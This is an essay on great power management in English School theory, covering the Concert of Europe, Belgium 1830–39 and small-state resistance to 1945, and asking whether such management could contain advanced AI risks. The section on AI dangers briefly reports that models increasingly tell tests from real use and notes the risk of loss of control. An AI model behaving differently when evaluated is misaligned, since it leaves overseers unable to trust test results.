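# Great Power Management and the Containment of Advanced AI Risks

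## What great power management means

Great power management is the practice by which the strongest states regulate their relations with one another and direct the affairs of other states to maintain order. They claim special rights and accept, or say they accept, special duties in return. The idea belongs to the English School, a tradition in international relations that studies states as members of a society with shared rules and practices. The usual examples are the Concert of Europe, in which the European powers consulted one another regularly after 1815, and US-Soviet dealings over nuclear weapons. More recently, scholars have asked whether the same practice could contain the dangers of advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors.

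Great power management places demands both on the states that practice it and on those that live under it. The Australian scholar Hedley Bull gave the fullest account of it in 1977, with nuclear weapons much in mind, and most later writers start from Bull's definitions, even when they disagree with them.

### States as members of a society

The English School grew out of a committee of British historians, philosophers and diplomats who began meeting in 1959 to work out a theory of international politics. In its standard text, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull argues that states can form a society without a common government above them. "Anarchical" refers only to the absence of such a government.

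States form a system when they have regular dealings and must take account of one another. They form an international society when they also regard themselves as bound by common rules and take part in common institutions. European rulers, for example, fought, traded and signed treaties with the Ottoman Empire for centuries before they formally admitted it to the public law of Europe in 1856. *Bull, Hedley (1932–85)* (Kerr, 2018) contrasts Bull's view with that of the American theorists who pictured states as separate, self-contained billiard balls that meet only in collision. Bull thought that states had enough other contact to behave, at least to some degree, as parts of a whole.

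An institution, in this vocabulary, is a settled practice and has no offices or staff. Bull counted five: the balance of power, international law, diplomacy, war, and the great powers. He included war because he saw it as more than a clash of forces. The parties recognise one another as entitled to fight, and they share some idea of what fighting is for. Great power management is an institution in the same sense. It can exist without a treaty or a secretariat, and the existence of a treaty does not mean that great powers are practising it.

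Regime theory, another large body of work on international cooperation, uses the word differently. *The primary institutions of international society* explains that regime theorists mostly study how self-interested states negotiate rules on a single issue, such as fishing or arms control, while English School writers concentrate on common interests and shared values across international society as a whole. On AI, a regime theorist would ask whether a given agreement benefits each signatory, while someone following Bull would first ask whether Washington and Beijing believe they share a responsibility at all.

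The purpose of all five institutions is order, which Bull defined as a pattern of conduct that sustains certain elementary goals. These include the survival of the society of states itself, the independence of its members, peace as the normal condition, limits on violence and the keeping of promises. The goals can conflict, and Bull put the survival of the society first. Great powers have sacrificed small states to it, or claimed to. Prussia, Austria and Russia partitioned Poland in the eighteenth century and cited the balance of power among themselves. Order in this sense therefore differs from justice, and Bull devoted a chapter to the tension between them.

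### Who counts as a great power

Bull's chapter on the subject, *The Great Powers and International Order*, opens by defining a great power. First, it has peers. The term "great power" implies a club with a rule of membership, so a single state that dominated all the others would be an empire or a world hegemon instead. Second, it is in the front rank of military strength, with no class of states above it. Third, its own people and other states recognise it as having special rights and duties. It has a right to help settle questions that affect the peace and security of the whole system, and a duty to adjust its policies to the responsibility this brings.

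The requirement of recognition matters most. Bull denied the title to Napoleonic France and Nazi Germany because, although they had the armies, neither their own leaders nor others regarded them as having such duties. Some scholars would keep only the military test, under which a great power is any state whose reputation for armed strength others may match but not clearly surpass. That definition is easier to apply, but it separates being a great power from managing anything, so it gives no reason to expect the strongest states to look after more than themselves.

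Friedmann (2014), in *Towards a Genealogy of Great Powers and Responsibility*, raises a harder problem. On the usual account, special responsibilities reflect a state's greater capacity and justify its special rights, and a rising state earns its place by meeting them. But a state that tries to prove its greatness by fulfilling duties set by others does not look like a great power, since greatness has historically meant having one's own standards accepted as equal. Friedmann's example is the European Union, which invited China to cooperate over African development around 2007 and 2008 even though European principles of good governance and human rights marked China as an irresponsible power there. This suggests that powers may be able to manage a problem together without approving of one another, which matters for any arrangement that has to include both the United States and China.

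### What great powers do for order

Bull argues that inequality of power simplifies international politics. When some states are much stronger than others, the outcome of many disputes is clear in advance, and the strong can settle other disputes without consulting everybody. Nearly two hundred equally powerful states would have far more to fight about. Great powers can add to this effect deliberately, and in *The Anarchical Society* Bull sorts their contributions into six functions. Three concern the great powers' relations with one another, and three concern how they use their superior strength over other states.

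Great powers can preserve the general balance among themselves, so that none can dictate to the rest. Richard Nixon's administration gained a counterweight to the Soviet Union when it began its opening to Communist China in 1969, a move Friedmann describes as an effort to make the Cold War manageable. Great powers can also avoid crises or control them once they start. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Finally, they can limit wars, including those of their friends. In October 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, but together sponsored the Security Council's call for a ceasefire.

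A great power can act alone to control other states in its own region. Bull distinguished three degrees of such control, which Wilson (1999) sets out in a review of *The Anarchical Society*. Dominance is the habitual use of force against weaker neighbours with no regard for their sovereignty. Primacy needs neither force nor threats, and Bull's example was the American position in NATO. Hegemony lies between the two. A hegemonic power uses or threatens force, but not habitually, and Bull's example was the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe. He credited Soviet hegemony with contributing to order because it kept territorial quarrels, such as the one between Poland and East Germany, from surfacing in politics. He did not deny that it also involved force, including sending tanks into Budapest in 1956 and Prague in 1968.

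Great powers can also agree to respect one another's spheres of influence. Britain and Russia did so in 1907, when they divided Persia into a Russian zone in the north, a British zone in the south-east and a neutral zone between them. The agreement eased a long rivalry between London and St Petersburg, but the two governments did not consult Persia.

The remaining function is joint action. Bull drew on Carsten Holbraad's analysis of its two forms, the concert and the condominium. In a concert, several great powers consult regularly to settle disputes jointly and avoid acting alone. In a condominium, two or more of them rule together over matters that concern everyone. The joint American and Soviet drafting of the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came closer to a condominium than anything else in the Cold War, and smaller states said so at the time.

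Bull presented the six functions as roles that great powers can play, not as a description of what they usually do, and added that they often behave so as to promote disorder. Wilson says he does not see what this qualification clarifies, but it lets us judge whether a particular power has fallen short of the role. Without it, the theory would be an apology for whatever strong states happen to do. *Bull's Political Vision* (2017), a reassessment forty years on, likewise credits Bull with seeing that great powers can both sustain and undermine world order.

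### Management or mere power?

The sharpest objection to the concept is that it adds nothing. In a 2016 essay for E-International Relations, Alexander Astrov argues that each half of Bull's scheme reduces to a more familiar idea. When great powers manage their relations with one another, the result is hard to distinguish from the balance of power, which Bull had already listed as a separate institution. When they exploit their superior strength over lesser states, international society starts to look like the world realists describe, in which the strong do what their capabilities allow. Astrov adds that later attempts to explain what the great powers' rights consist of, beginning with Ian Clark's, bring back the domestic analogy that Bull had tried to avoid, in which relations among states are modeled on authority within a state.

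The objection is strong against the list of functions alone, since a purely selfish power might also balance, restrain itself in crises and police its neighbours. Management differs from power in that others acknowledge a right to it. In a 2002 foreword to Bull's book, Andrew Hurrell argues that studying great powers means asking how far other states see their managerial role as legitimate, not just how much order they can impose by coercion. Great powers' rights come with duties, and *Contemporary Great Power Relations* lists both. Great powers enjoy spheres of influence, privileged seats in international organisations and the largest say over what diplomats discuss. In exchange, they owe crisis management, restraint towards one another, and leadership on problems that threaten international society as a whole.

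AI falls under that last duty, which is broader than anything Bull had in mind. *Great power management in international society* (Cui and Buzan, 2016) traces how the practice has changed since the eighteenth century and extends its functions from war and peace to newer security problems, including climate change.

### How the powers keep the role acceptable

Bull thought the great powers could carry out their managerial functions only if a large enough part of the society of states clearly accepted those functions. He closed the chapter with advice on how to keep that legitimacy.

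Great powers should leave their special position partly unspoken. International society rests on sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing whatever their power. Openly declaring a higher rank would, in a phrase Wilson quotes, "engender more antagonism than the international order could support". Wilson calls this a paradox, since Bull also says that inequality helps to produce order. But governments can accept that one state is much stronger than another and still resist signing a document that makes it their superior. The United Nations is the main exception, and it shows the tension between equality and rank. According to Bisley's *Great Powers in the Changing International Order*, its founders meant it to be universal and to protect the rights of every sovereign state, yet it gave a few powers a special status. Friedmann finds hardly any room left for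 formal great-power status outside the Security Council.

Bull also advised the powers to avoid conspicuously disorderly acts. Other states will soon stop accepting a power as a manager if it invades a neighbour or breaks agreements it asks others to keep. Bull had little confidence that the powers would follow this advice, and by 1980 he was openly critical of both superpowers.

Bull also advised the great powers to meet some of the demands for just change. In the 1970s poorer countries wanted a fairer share of the world's wealth, African states wanted an end to white minority rule in the south of their continent, and states without nuclear weapons objected to the privileges of those that had them. He thought such concessions were prudent because a state that sees no benefit for itself in the existing order has no reason to defend it.

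Lastly, the great powers should include secondary powers, the states below the first rank that have influence in their own regions. A large regional state gains a stake in the arrangement if it helps manage its neighbourhood, but becomes the natural leader of resistance if it is left out. The great powers give up some control by including these states, and find it harder to agree as they admit more partners.

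The advice is partly manipulative, as smaller states have noticed for two centuries. Great powers can hide a hierarchy without justifying it, and they can stop making concessions once they have secured consent. A defender of Bull would reply that small states also gain from an order in which the strong feel obliged to explain themselves. Both points bear on AI, where the few countries able to build the most capable systems would be asking countries that do not yet have the technology to accept limits on it.

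### The dangers that AI poses

Four dangers are at issue. In February 2026, more than a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report 2026 to inform governments. The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Two of the four dangers clearly fit these categories. The other two come from rivalry between states, a subject on which the English School is more useful than the technical literature.

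Misuse by criminals or states includes AI-assisted cyberattacks, fraud, manipulation and help with biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI in cyber operations. They also reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Great powers share an interest in stopping terrorists from misusing AI in these ways, but they have much less interest in stopping their own intelligence services.

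Loss of control occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot easily correct or stop them. The experts disagreed about how likely this is, but reported that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes a reassuring test result less reliable. Loss of control could happen without a hostile government. It could start in a careful country as well as a careless one, and might not stay there. Of the four dangers, it comes closest to a common enemy, provided that governments believe in it.

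Military accident or escalation is the AI risk closest to Bull's own concerns. An AI system that interprets radar returns or proposes targets may mistake an exercise for an attack, and officers who rely on it may have only minutes to question it. Opposing systems that react to each other could escalate a clash before either government has made a decision. The great powers' traditional functions of controlling crises and limiting wars apply here almost unchanged.

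The remaining danger is a race that erodes caution. A government or company that fears falling behind will be tempted to test less and release sooner. The first edition of the same assessment, in January 2025, warned that competitive pressure may lead both to give risk management a lower priority. This danger conflicts with Bull's scheme, in which the first duty of great powers in maintaining order is to preserve the balance of power. In AI, the effort to keep level with a rival is the race, so pursuing balance may undermine order here, though it served order in another field, unless the rivals find a way to stay level at a slower speed.

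### Five questions for every case

Bull's account suggests five questions to ask about each historical case and each AI proposal. The list is an interpretation, since *The Anarchical Society* contains no such test, and the question about detection in particular rests more on what Bull assumes than on what he argues.

The definition of a great power requires a group of peers, military strength of the first rank and recognition by others, and with AI these criteria may not identify the same states. Russia has a nuclear arsenal of the first rank, but the leading AI developers are American and Chinese, and they are companies, not states. *Bull's Political Vision* rejects as untenable today Bull's insistence that private dealings across borders matter little compared with those of states. AI is strong evidence for that criticism, because companies build it and sell it worldwide.

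The great powers must also think the danger outweighs their rivalry. International society depends on an awareness of common interests, and rivals cooperate when they fear some outcome more than each other's gains. Nuclear war met that condition for long stretches of the Cold War. Whether loss of control over AI meets it now depends as much on leaders' beliefs as on the facts. A leader who expects AI to bring a decisive advantage may accept a risk that others would refuse.

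Great power management also depends on whether the powers restrain themselves. All three functions they perform in their relations with one another require restraint, as does the advice to avoid conspicuously disorderly acts. If the strongest states limited everyone except themselves, the arrangement might still be of some use, for instance against terrorists, but it would not reduce the AI race or the military dangers.

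The powers must also be able to detect a breach and act on it. Bull could largely take this for granted, because superior strength in 1977 meant fleets, armies and missiles that satellites could count. Large data centres are visible too, but a finished AI model is software that fits on a few storage drives. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, no great power can recall it. Traditional preponderance may not give the powers much control over AI models.

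The final question is whether other states accept the arrangement. To win acceptance, Bull advised great powers not to assert their rank openly, to meet some demands for just change, and to accommodate secondary powers. Silence is not enough to show acceptance, because a state may simply be powerless, as Persia was when it was partitioned in 1907. Better evidence is whether smaller states, when they have a choice, join the arrangement, comply with it even at some disadvantage to themselves, or look for partners to build an alternative.

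## The Concert of Europe, 1815 to 1914

Great power management first took a regular form in Europe after the defeat of Napoleon. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia had fought France, in various combinations, for most of the years since 1792, and when Napoleon escaped from exile in 1815 they had to defeat him again at Waterloo. On 20 November 1815 the four allies signed the Quadruple Alliance in Paris. Most of its articles concerned France, and each ally promised 60,000 men if the French attacked the army that was to occupy part of their country. But in Article VI the four also agreed to renew their meetings "at fixed periods", to consult on their common interests and to consider what would best preserve the peace of Europe.

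According to Defence-in-Depth's *The Concert of Europe* (2014), the British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, hoped that regular meetings of Europe's leaders would head off crises before they became wars. Governments had often held congresses to end wars, but hardly ever to manage a peace. The treaty gave the powers little to build on, and the encyclopedia entry *Concert of Europe* calls its Article VI "a slender thread on which to weave a century's diplomacy". They never set up a secretariat or wrote down procedures, and the Concert was an institution only in Bull's sense of a settled practice.

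### Congresses and conferences

The four allies held their first peacetime congress in 1818 at Aix-la-Chapelle (now Aachen, Germany), mainly to deal with France. The 1815 settlement allowed them to keep troops in France for up to five years. They agreed to leave after three, once France had settled the rest of its war debt at 265 million francs. They also invited the restored French monarchy to join their consultations, but secretly renewed their wartime alliance against France as a hedge. France thus joined the four in running the settlement that followed its defeat.

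Hansard's *Convention between his Britannic Majesty and his Most Christian Majesty*, the British Parliament's printing of the Aix papers, contains two further decisions. The powers dropped the idea of meeting at fixed periods and agreed to arrange each meeting through diplomatic channels as the need arose. They also promised to discuss other states' affairs only at those states' formal request and with their participation. This gave the smaller courts, which had protested against their exclusion from the main decisions at Vienna in 1814, a right on paper to take part.

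Three more congresses followed quickly, at Troppau in 1820, Laibach in 1821 and Verona in 1822. After that, sovereigns and foreign ministers left most of the work to ambassadors, who met in one capital, usually chaired by the host country's foreign minister. The ambassadors already lived in the city and could stay in session for months while they waited for instructions. *The Concert of Europe and Great-Power Governance Today* (Lascurettes, 2017) lists 26 congresses and conferences between 1814 and 1913, fewer than ten of them congresses in the strict sense. The leaders met only twice after 1822, in 1856 and 1878, each time to settle the results of a war.

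### Rules of conduct

The Concert's important rules were mostly unwritten. In his 1976 article *The Concert of Europe*, Richard Elrod tried to identify the assumptions and procedures that restrained the great powers from 1815 to 1854. Three of the rules were that a great power should consult the others before acting on a European question, that nobody should change the territorial settlement without the great powers' consent, and that no great power should be humiliated, in either its vital interests or its prestige.

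Governments that consulted one another gave up the advantage of surprise. *From Balance to Concert* (Jervis 1985) notes that they often told the others what they planned even when they knew the others would object. A government that heard the objections first could still drop the plan. Consultation also let the powers restrain one another by acting together. When Russia seemed ready to go to war with the Ottoman Empire over the Greek revolt of the 1820s, the British foreign secretary George Canning chose to act with Russia so that it would not act alone. *The Conduct of Conduct* (McMillan 2007) describes this as a new use of alliances. Eighteenth-century governments mostly formed alliances against outside powers, whereas after 1815 a government might join one to restrain a dangerous partner. McMillan adds that such efforts "failed all the time".

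The powers supported the territorial rule with formal promises to take nothing for themselves. In the 1827 treaty on Greece, for example, Britain, France and Russia renounced any gain of territory, exclusive influence or special commercial advantage. The rule had limits. According to Lascurettes, each power had a sphere in which the rest usually deferred to it, such as Austria's in northern Italy, and could send troops there without breaking the understanding. In 1846 Austria, with the agreement of Prussia and Russia, annexed the free city of Kraków, a small republic that the Congress of Vienna had created. Britain and France protested but did nothing more.

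The rule against humiliating a great power extended even to matters that look trivial now. By Elrod's account, the powers would never invite a second-rank state to a conference if it was an enemy of one of the five. Jervis explains this caution by the belief among rulers after 1815 that war and revolution caused each other. A government that lost face abroad might fall at home, and the effects could spread. Ministers still threatened one another often, though they seldom carried out the threats.

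### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The Belgian question tested all of these rules. In 1815 the powers had joined the mostly Catholic southern Netherlands to the Dutch kingdom of William I to form a stronger barrier against France. The southerners rebelled in Brussels in August 1830, drove the Dutch army out of the city in September and declared independence in October. William asked the powers for help. Prussia and Russia sympathised with him. France, which had just had its own revolution, warned Prussia that if Prussian troops entered Belgium, French troops would follow.

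Instead the ambassadors of the five powers met in London on 4 November 1830, first under Lord Aberdeen and within weeks under Lord Palmerston, the new British foreign secretary. They first called for a ceasefire. In December they accepted that the kingdom would have to be divided, which the three eastern courts had not wanted. A rising in Poland helped by occupying the Russian army. In January 1831 the conference proposed borders, declared that Belgium would be permanently neutral, and recorded the five powers' pledge not to seek "any augmentation of territory, any exclusive influence" there.

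The five powers next applied the pledge to the choice of a king, agreeing that no member of their own ruling families could take the Belgian throne. The Belgian assembly nevertheless elected a son of Louis-Philippe, the king of the French, who declined on his son's behalf rather than face the other four powers. The Belgians then chose Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with British connections.

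William rejected the terms the conference offered that summer, and in August 1831 the Dutch army invaded and beat the Belgians within ten days. Leopold called for French help, and the Dutch withdrew when a French army marched in. The other powers worried about how to get the French out. Palmerston threatened war if they stayed, and they had gone by the end of September. The conference then rewrote the terms in William's favour, giving him parts of Limburg and Luxembourg that the Belgians held. The Dutch had got a better offer after breaking the ceasefire, so force could still improve a state's position under the Concert.

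William refused this offer too, and kept a garrison in the citadel of Antwerp. On 22 October 1832 Britain and France signed a convention to compel the Dutch to give it up. The two navies blockaded the Dutch coast and a French army besieged the citadel, which surrendered on 23 December. Austria, Prussia and Russia would not take part in coercing a fellow monarch, but did not intervene to stop it. The French handed the citadel to the Belgians and withdrew for the second time.

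William held out until 1838. When the conference reopened, the Belgians objected to giving up land they had governed for years, but the powers forced them to. In the treaties of 19 April 1839 the five powers guaranteed Belgium as an independent and perpetually neutral state. The guarantee lasted until August 1914, when Germany invaded and Britain cited the treaty when it went to war.

The outcome was a success by the standard of great-power peace. Five governments with opposed sympathies dismantled part of their own settlement without fighting each other, and France gained nothing from two military campaigns. The Dutch and the Belgians would judge the outcome differently. Both sent representatives to London, but the five powers wrote the terms and eventually imposed them on each side in turn. The process also took more than eight years.

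### Where the Concert broke down

The powers had never agreed on what their alliance was for. In January 1820 Spanish officers began a revolt that forced their king to accept a liberal constitution, and Tsar Alexander I of Russia wanted the alliance to respond. In a State Paper that May, Castlereagh argued that the allies had united to contain French power, not to govern the world or supervise the internal affairs of other states. He added that a British government that answered to Parliament could not go to war for an abstract principle.

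A revolution in Naples in July 1820 forced the allies to confront the question of intervention. At Troppau in November, Austria, Prussia and Russia declared that a state which changed its government by revolution, and so threatened others, was no longer a member of the European alliance. They pledged to bring it back, by force if necessary. Britain and France sent only observers. Castlereagh's reply to the Troppau Protocol was narrower than its reputation suggests. He accepted that a state might act against a revolution that endangered it directly, as the one in Naples arguably endangered Austria, and Britain did not oppose the Austrian army that restored the Neapolitan king's power in 1821. He rejected a general right of intervention, laid down in advance and exercised in the name of the alliance.

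Some historians date the end of the Concert to this quarrel. Elrod disagreed, and the Belgian settlement supports him, since the same five governments reached it ten years later without having resolved the quarrel. They had in effect agreed not to deal with domestic revolutions jointly. But the dispute did lasting damage to trust. From the 1830s Palmerston encouraged liberals abroad, and the eastern powers drew closer together in response.

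The revolutions of 1848 removed Metternich, the Austrian chancellor and the last of the Concert's founders still in office. Lascurettes argues that the new leaders had less experience of the system and more reason to fear public opinion, so they found it harder to justify concessions to foreign governments that their own people disliked. In 1853 Russia occupied Ottoman territory on the Danube to press its claim to protect Orthodox Christians. Ambassadors in Vienna drafted a compromise note, which Russia accepted. The Ottoman government insisted on changes, Russia refused them, and in March 1854 Britain and France went to war on the Ottoman side.

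The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a navy in the Black Sea, a restriction on its own coastline that no great power had accepted since the settlement with France. The American historian Paul Schroeder thought the western powers had broken the Concert's first law, against humiliating a great power. Russia renounced the restriction in 1870, while France was losing a war to Prussia, and a conference in London legalised the change the following year. It also declared that no state could release itself from a treaty without the consent of the other parties. By then Prussia had fought Denmark, Austria and France and created a German empire, and no conference had managed to prevent any of this.

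Conferences nevertheless continued, and some of them worked. In 1912 and 1913 the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, chaired meetings of ambassadors in London that kept the first Balkan War from drawing in the great powers. He tried the same method in the crisis that followed the assassination of the Austrian archduke in Sarajevo, proposing on 26 July 1914 that the German, French and Italian ambassadors meet in London. Germany refused the next day. Its ministers said that such a conference would amount to putting Austria before a court over its quarrel with Serbia, and on 28 July Austria declared war on Serbia. Jervis notes that French leaders drew a sinister conclusion from the refusal to let the other powers have a say. A government that would not consult the others probably wanted an outcome they would not accept.

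### Did the Concert keep the peace?

The great powers spent far less time at war with each other after 1815. Between 1715 and 1815, there were seven wars with at least one of the five powers on each side, counting the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars as one each, and they filled about 45 of the hundred years. There were no such wars from 1815 until 1854. Four took place between 1854 and 1871: the Crimean War and the wars of Italian and German unification in 1859, 1866 and 1870. Together they lasted less than four years, and no others followed until 1914. Smaller states also fared better than before. In data that Lascurettes cites, no European state ceased to exist between 1815 and 1859, although that count leaves out Kraków.

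Europe's 38 years without a great-power war were probably not luck. If such wars had kept occurring at random at the old rate of seven a century, the chance of going that long without one would have been about 7 per cent. But this does not show that the Concert caused the peace. The count begins just after the worst of the wars, when every treasury was empty, and that could explain the peace without the Concert. The gap from 1871 to 1914 was longer, at 43 years, and most scholars think the Concert was weak or dead in that period. Governments could evidently avoid war with one another for a generation by other means, including alliances and deterrence.

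Schroeder made the strongest claim for the Concert. He argued that statesmen learned from the disasters of 1792 to 1815 that the old competitive politics had failed, and began to practise a different kind. Lindley, an American scholar of the period, writes that Schroeder saw this change as a revolution in diplomacy. Part of Schroeder's evidence is that nineteenth-century ministers repeatedly settled bitter disputes by agreement, and he could find nothing like this in the eighteenth century.

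Jervis gives less weight to changes in how leaders thought and more to changes in their incentives. He argues that a concert forms only after a large war against a state that threatened to dominate all the others. Such a war undermines two conditions that ordinary balance-of-power politics depends on. Governments normally treat any state as a possible ally, but afterward the victors see the defeated power as uniquely dangerous and feel tied to one another. Governments also normally treat war as a usable tool, but the victors now fear it.

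The reasoning rests on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a model in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. For either party, call the payoff from exploiting a cooperator T, from mutual cooperation R, from mutual conflict P, and from being the one exploited S, where T is greater than R, R than P, and P than S. Played once, the game gives each side a reason to exploit. If it goes on indefinitely, and one betrayal ends cooperation for good, then cooperating pays whenever

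w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government puts on the next round compared with this one.

Jervis makes his argument without numbers, but invented payoffs can illustrate it. Suppose that in ordinary times T, R, P and S are 10, 6, 4 and 0. Then w must be at least 4/6, or about 0.67, and only a fairly patient government will cooperate. After a ruinous common war, renewed conflict looks terrible, and a government that cheats gains little because its other allies will turn against it. If the payoffs become 7, 6, −4 and −5, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, and almost any government will cooperate. The gap between P and S also shrinks, so a government risks less by cooperating first. Jervis attributes this smaller risk partly to third parties who would help a victim.

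The same account explains why concerts decay. Memories of the war fade, the defeated state comes to look normal, and each government remembers its own concessions better than those of others. Jervis dates the Concert from 1815 to 1854, with its strongest phase over by 1822. He finds only two others in modern history, in 1919 to 1920 and 1945 to 1946, both so brief that one might doubt they existed. After the First World War, the United States and Russia dropped out. After the Second, the victors removed the common danger by dividing Germany, and the two superpowers, armed with nuclear weapons, could each provide for their own security.

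Sceptics reply that the powers behaved much as they would have without the Concert. The best test is the long decline of the Ottoman Empire, where the temptation to seize territory was greatest. Korina Kagan examined the powers' conduct there between 1821 and 1841 and concluded that the Concert's effect was a myth. Matthew Rendall's more cautious study of Russia in the Greek crisis also favoured a balance-of-power explanation, but held that the powers were content with what they had. Russia went to war with the sultan in 1828 but stopped short of Constantinople in 1829. That year a committee of Russian officials advised the tsar that a weak Ottoman neighbour suited Russia better than whatever would replace it, a reason for restraint with no obvious connection to European norms.

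*Defensive Realism and the Concert of Europe* extends the argument to four of the worst crises between 1814 and 1848. It concludes that the balance of power kept working throughout and did much to restrain Russia, Prussia and above all France, but that all three also passed up gains that a greedier power might have pursued. The Egyptian crisis of 1840 illustrates both the balance of power and this self-restraint. The other four great powers signed an agreement against France's Egyptian client without consulting Paris. The French government talked of war, but Louis-Philippe backed down and dismissed the prime minister. The balance of power explains that retreat, but it explains less well why the victors then took care to bring France back as a signatory to the 1841 convention on the Turkish Straits.

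Lascurettes sides with those who think the Concert mattered, because its founders believed they were replacing balance-of-power politics and wrote consultation into a treaty when they could have relied on redrawn borders alone. This is better evidence of what they intended than of what restrained them in a crisis. The Belgian and Egyptian crises suggest that governments stopped because of the balance of power, and that the Concert's habits let them do so without a war or a lasting grievance. Exhaustion after the Napoleonic Wars, which neither side denies, probably made both more effective.

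### Conditions the case supplies

Exhaustion from a common war was the first condition for the Concert, and it is the hardest to reproduce. Humphreys (2017), in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that Jervis based the definition of a concert on a single example. If concerts can form only after a great war, nobody can set one up to prevent such a war, as modern advocates of a concert want to do. Humphreys proposes a looser test, under which a concert becomes possible when great powers find the consequences of disorder so severe that they would rather act together than risk them. Fear of a future disaster could in principle meet that test. However, the leaders of 1815 had lived through their disaster, and their successors lost the fear of another within about two generations.

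The powers were also roughly equal, in the limited sense that none could safely defy the rest. Britain was by far the richest, Russia had the greatest potential strength, and Prussia lagged behind both, but perhaps only Britain could have protected itself alone. Jervis adds that a concert needs more than two major powers, so that a state that suffers for cooperating can turn to others for help. An arrangement over AI between only the United States and China would lack this protection.

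The Concert was easier to run because its members were few and knew one another. Five governments could settle most questions through five representatives meeting in London. They disagreed about revolutions but, as the online encyclopedia EHNE points out, shared Christianity, the monarchical principle and some liberal ideas inherited from the eighteenth century. They did not have to argue for long about who belonged, because the states with the largest armies also controlled the land under negotiation.

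Finally, the dangers changed slowly. Everyone could see a border, and an army took weeks to cross one. The Belgian conference could leave William's refusal unanswered for years because a Dutch garrison in Antwerp was no more dangerous in 1832 than it had been in 1831. By 1914 governments no longer had that much time. Austria gave Serbia 48 hours to answer its ultimatum, and the German war plan depended on defeating France before Russia could finish mobilising, so the generals saw every day spent in conference as a day lost.

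## Smaller states against great-power privilege, 1815 to 1945

Smaller states objected to great power management from the start. In the Concert's early years, a government that disliked the great powers' decisions could do little more than withhold its signature or send a protest. By 1907 smaller states could outvote the great powers at a conference, and in 1945 they used amendments, speeches and the press to fight the veto in the new United Nations.

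### Spain and Württemberg

In June 1815 seven of the eight states that had signed the Peace of Paris the year before, France among them, signed the Final Act of the Congress of Vienna. Spain refused. Its envoy, Pedro Gómez Labrador, objected that the settlement gave the duchy of Parma, which a branch of the Spanish royal family claimed, to Napoleon's wife, and that the leading powers had decided this without Spain. Spain held out until May 1817 and gained something by it, since the powers agreed a month later that Parma would pass to the Spanish line when Napoleon's wife died. But Spain had been a great power itself and wanted to be consulted as one, not to defend weaker states.

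Württemberg, a south German kingdom of about a million and a half people, made the broader case against great-power privilege. At Verona in 1822 the great powers debated what to do about Spain's constitutional government without a Spanish representative present, although they had promised at Aix-la-Chapelle to let the states concerned take part. On 2 January 1823 Württemberg's foreign minister, Count Wintzingerode, protested in a circular to his envoys that the great powers had inherited the influence Napoleon had claimed over Europe. Austria, Prussia and Russia isolated the kingdom by withdrawing their envoys from Stuttgart, which did them almost no harm, and King William I replaced the minister within the year.

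### The court at The Hague, 1907

Critics were harder to isolate at the Second Hague Peace Conference, where each of the 44 states attending had one vote and nearly half were Latin American. The United States, Britain and Germany proposed a standing Court of Arbitral Justice with seventeen judges serving for twelve years. Eight great powers would each have a judge on the bench for the whole period, and the other states would take turns in the remaining nine seats.

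Ruy Barbosa, the head of the Brazilian delegation, opposed the plan. According to Obregón, he argued that it violated the equality of states by making the world's hierarchy permanent, and that it would lead to deadlock and an arms race. He reasoned that if armed strength brings rank and rank brings legal privileges, governments have one more reason to arm. In a speech excerpted in the Fundação Alexandre de Gusmão's *Rui Barbosa*, he compared a sovereign state to a free citizen in his own house. He wanted every state to appoint a judge. The sponsors replied that a bench of more than forty would be an assembly, not a court. Brazil was also concerned about its own rank, since the plan placed it well below the eight. Its opposition made it the leader of a Latin American coalition.

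An American proposal to have the states elect the judges also failed. The conference adopted a draft convention that left out how to choose them, and recommended that governments bring it into force once they had agreed on a method, which they never did. In 1920 a committee of jurists solved the problem by proposing that the League of Nations Council, where the great powers had permanent seats, and its Assembly, where every member had a vote, should each elect the judges of a new Permanent Court of International Justice, with a majority required in both. The Assembly and Council elected Barbosa to the first bench in 1921. The smaller states had blocked a court that favored the great powers in 1907, and they got a more equal one about fourteen years later, after a world war.

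### From the League to the Yalta formula

The League gave a few great powers permanent seats on its Council, but most decisions needed the agreement of all the members present, so any Council member, large or small, could block one. James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, counts as many as 15 vetoes in the Council and 58 in the Assembly. Japan voted down a condemnation of its invasion of Manchuria and then left. Germany and Italy also left, the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, and the United States never joined. According to James, wartime leaders concluded that the League had suffered from too many vetoes, its inability to command a military response, the absence of the United States and the resentment of the expelled Soviet Union.

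In 1944 the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted a successor to the League of Nations at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. It would have a Security Council of eleven members, with permanent seats for the four and, "in due course", France. All four governments wanted permanent members to have a veto, but they disagreed about whether a permanent member could vote on a dispute in which it was involved. The Soviet Union, which expected little support on the Council, insisted that it could. James concludes that American leaders needed a veto to win over the Senate, so the popular story in which Stalin imposed it on a reluctant Roosevelt is misleading.

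At Yalta in February 1945, Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed on a compromise. The Security Council could decide procedural matters by any seven votes, but all other decisions would need seven votes including those of all the permanent members. A party to a dispute would abstain while the Council tried to settle it peacefully, but could vote when the Council considered sanctions or force, so a permanent member could veto such measures against itself.

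### San Francisco, 1945

The conference to turn these drafts into a charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, and fifty nations eventually took part. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, each delegation had one vote, and decisions on questions of substance needed a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

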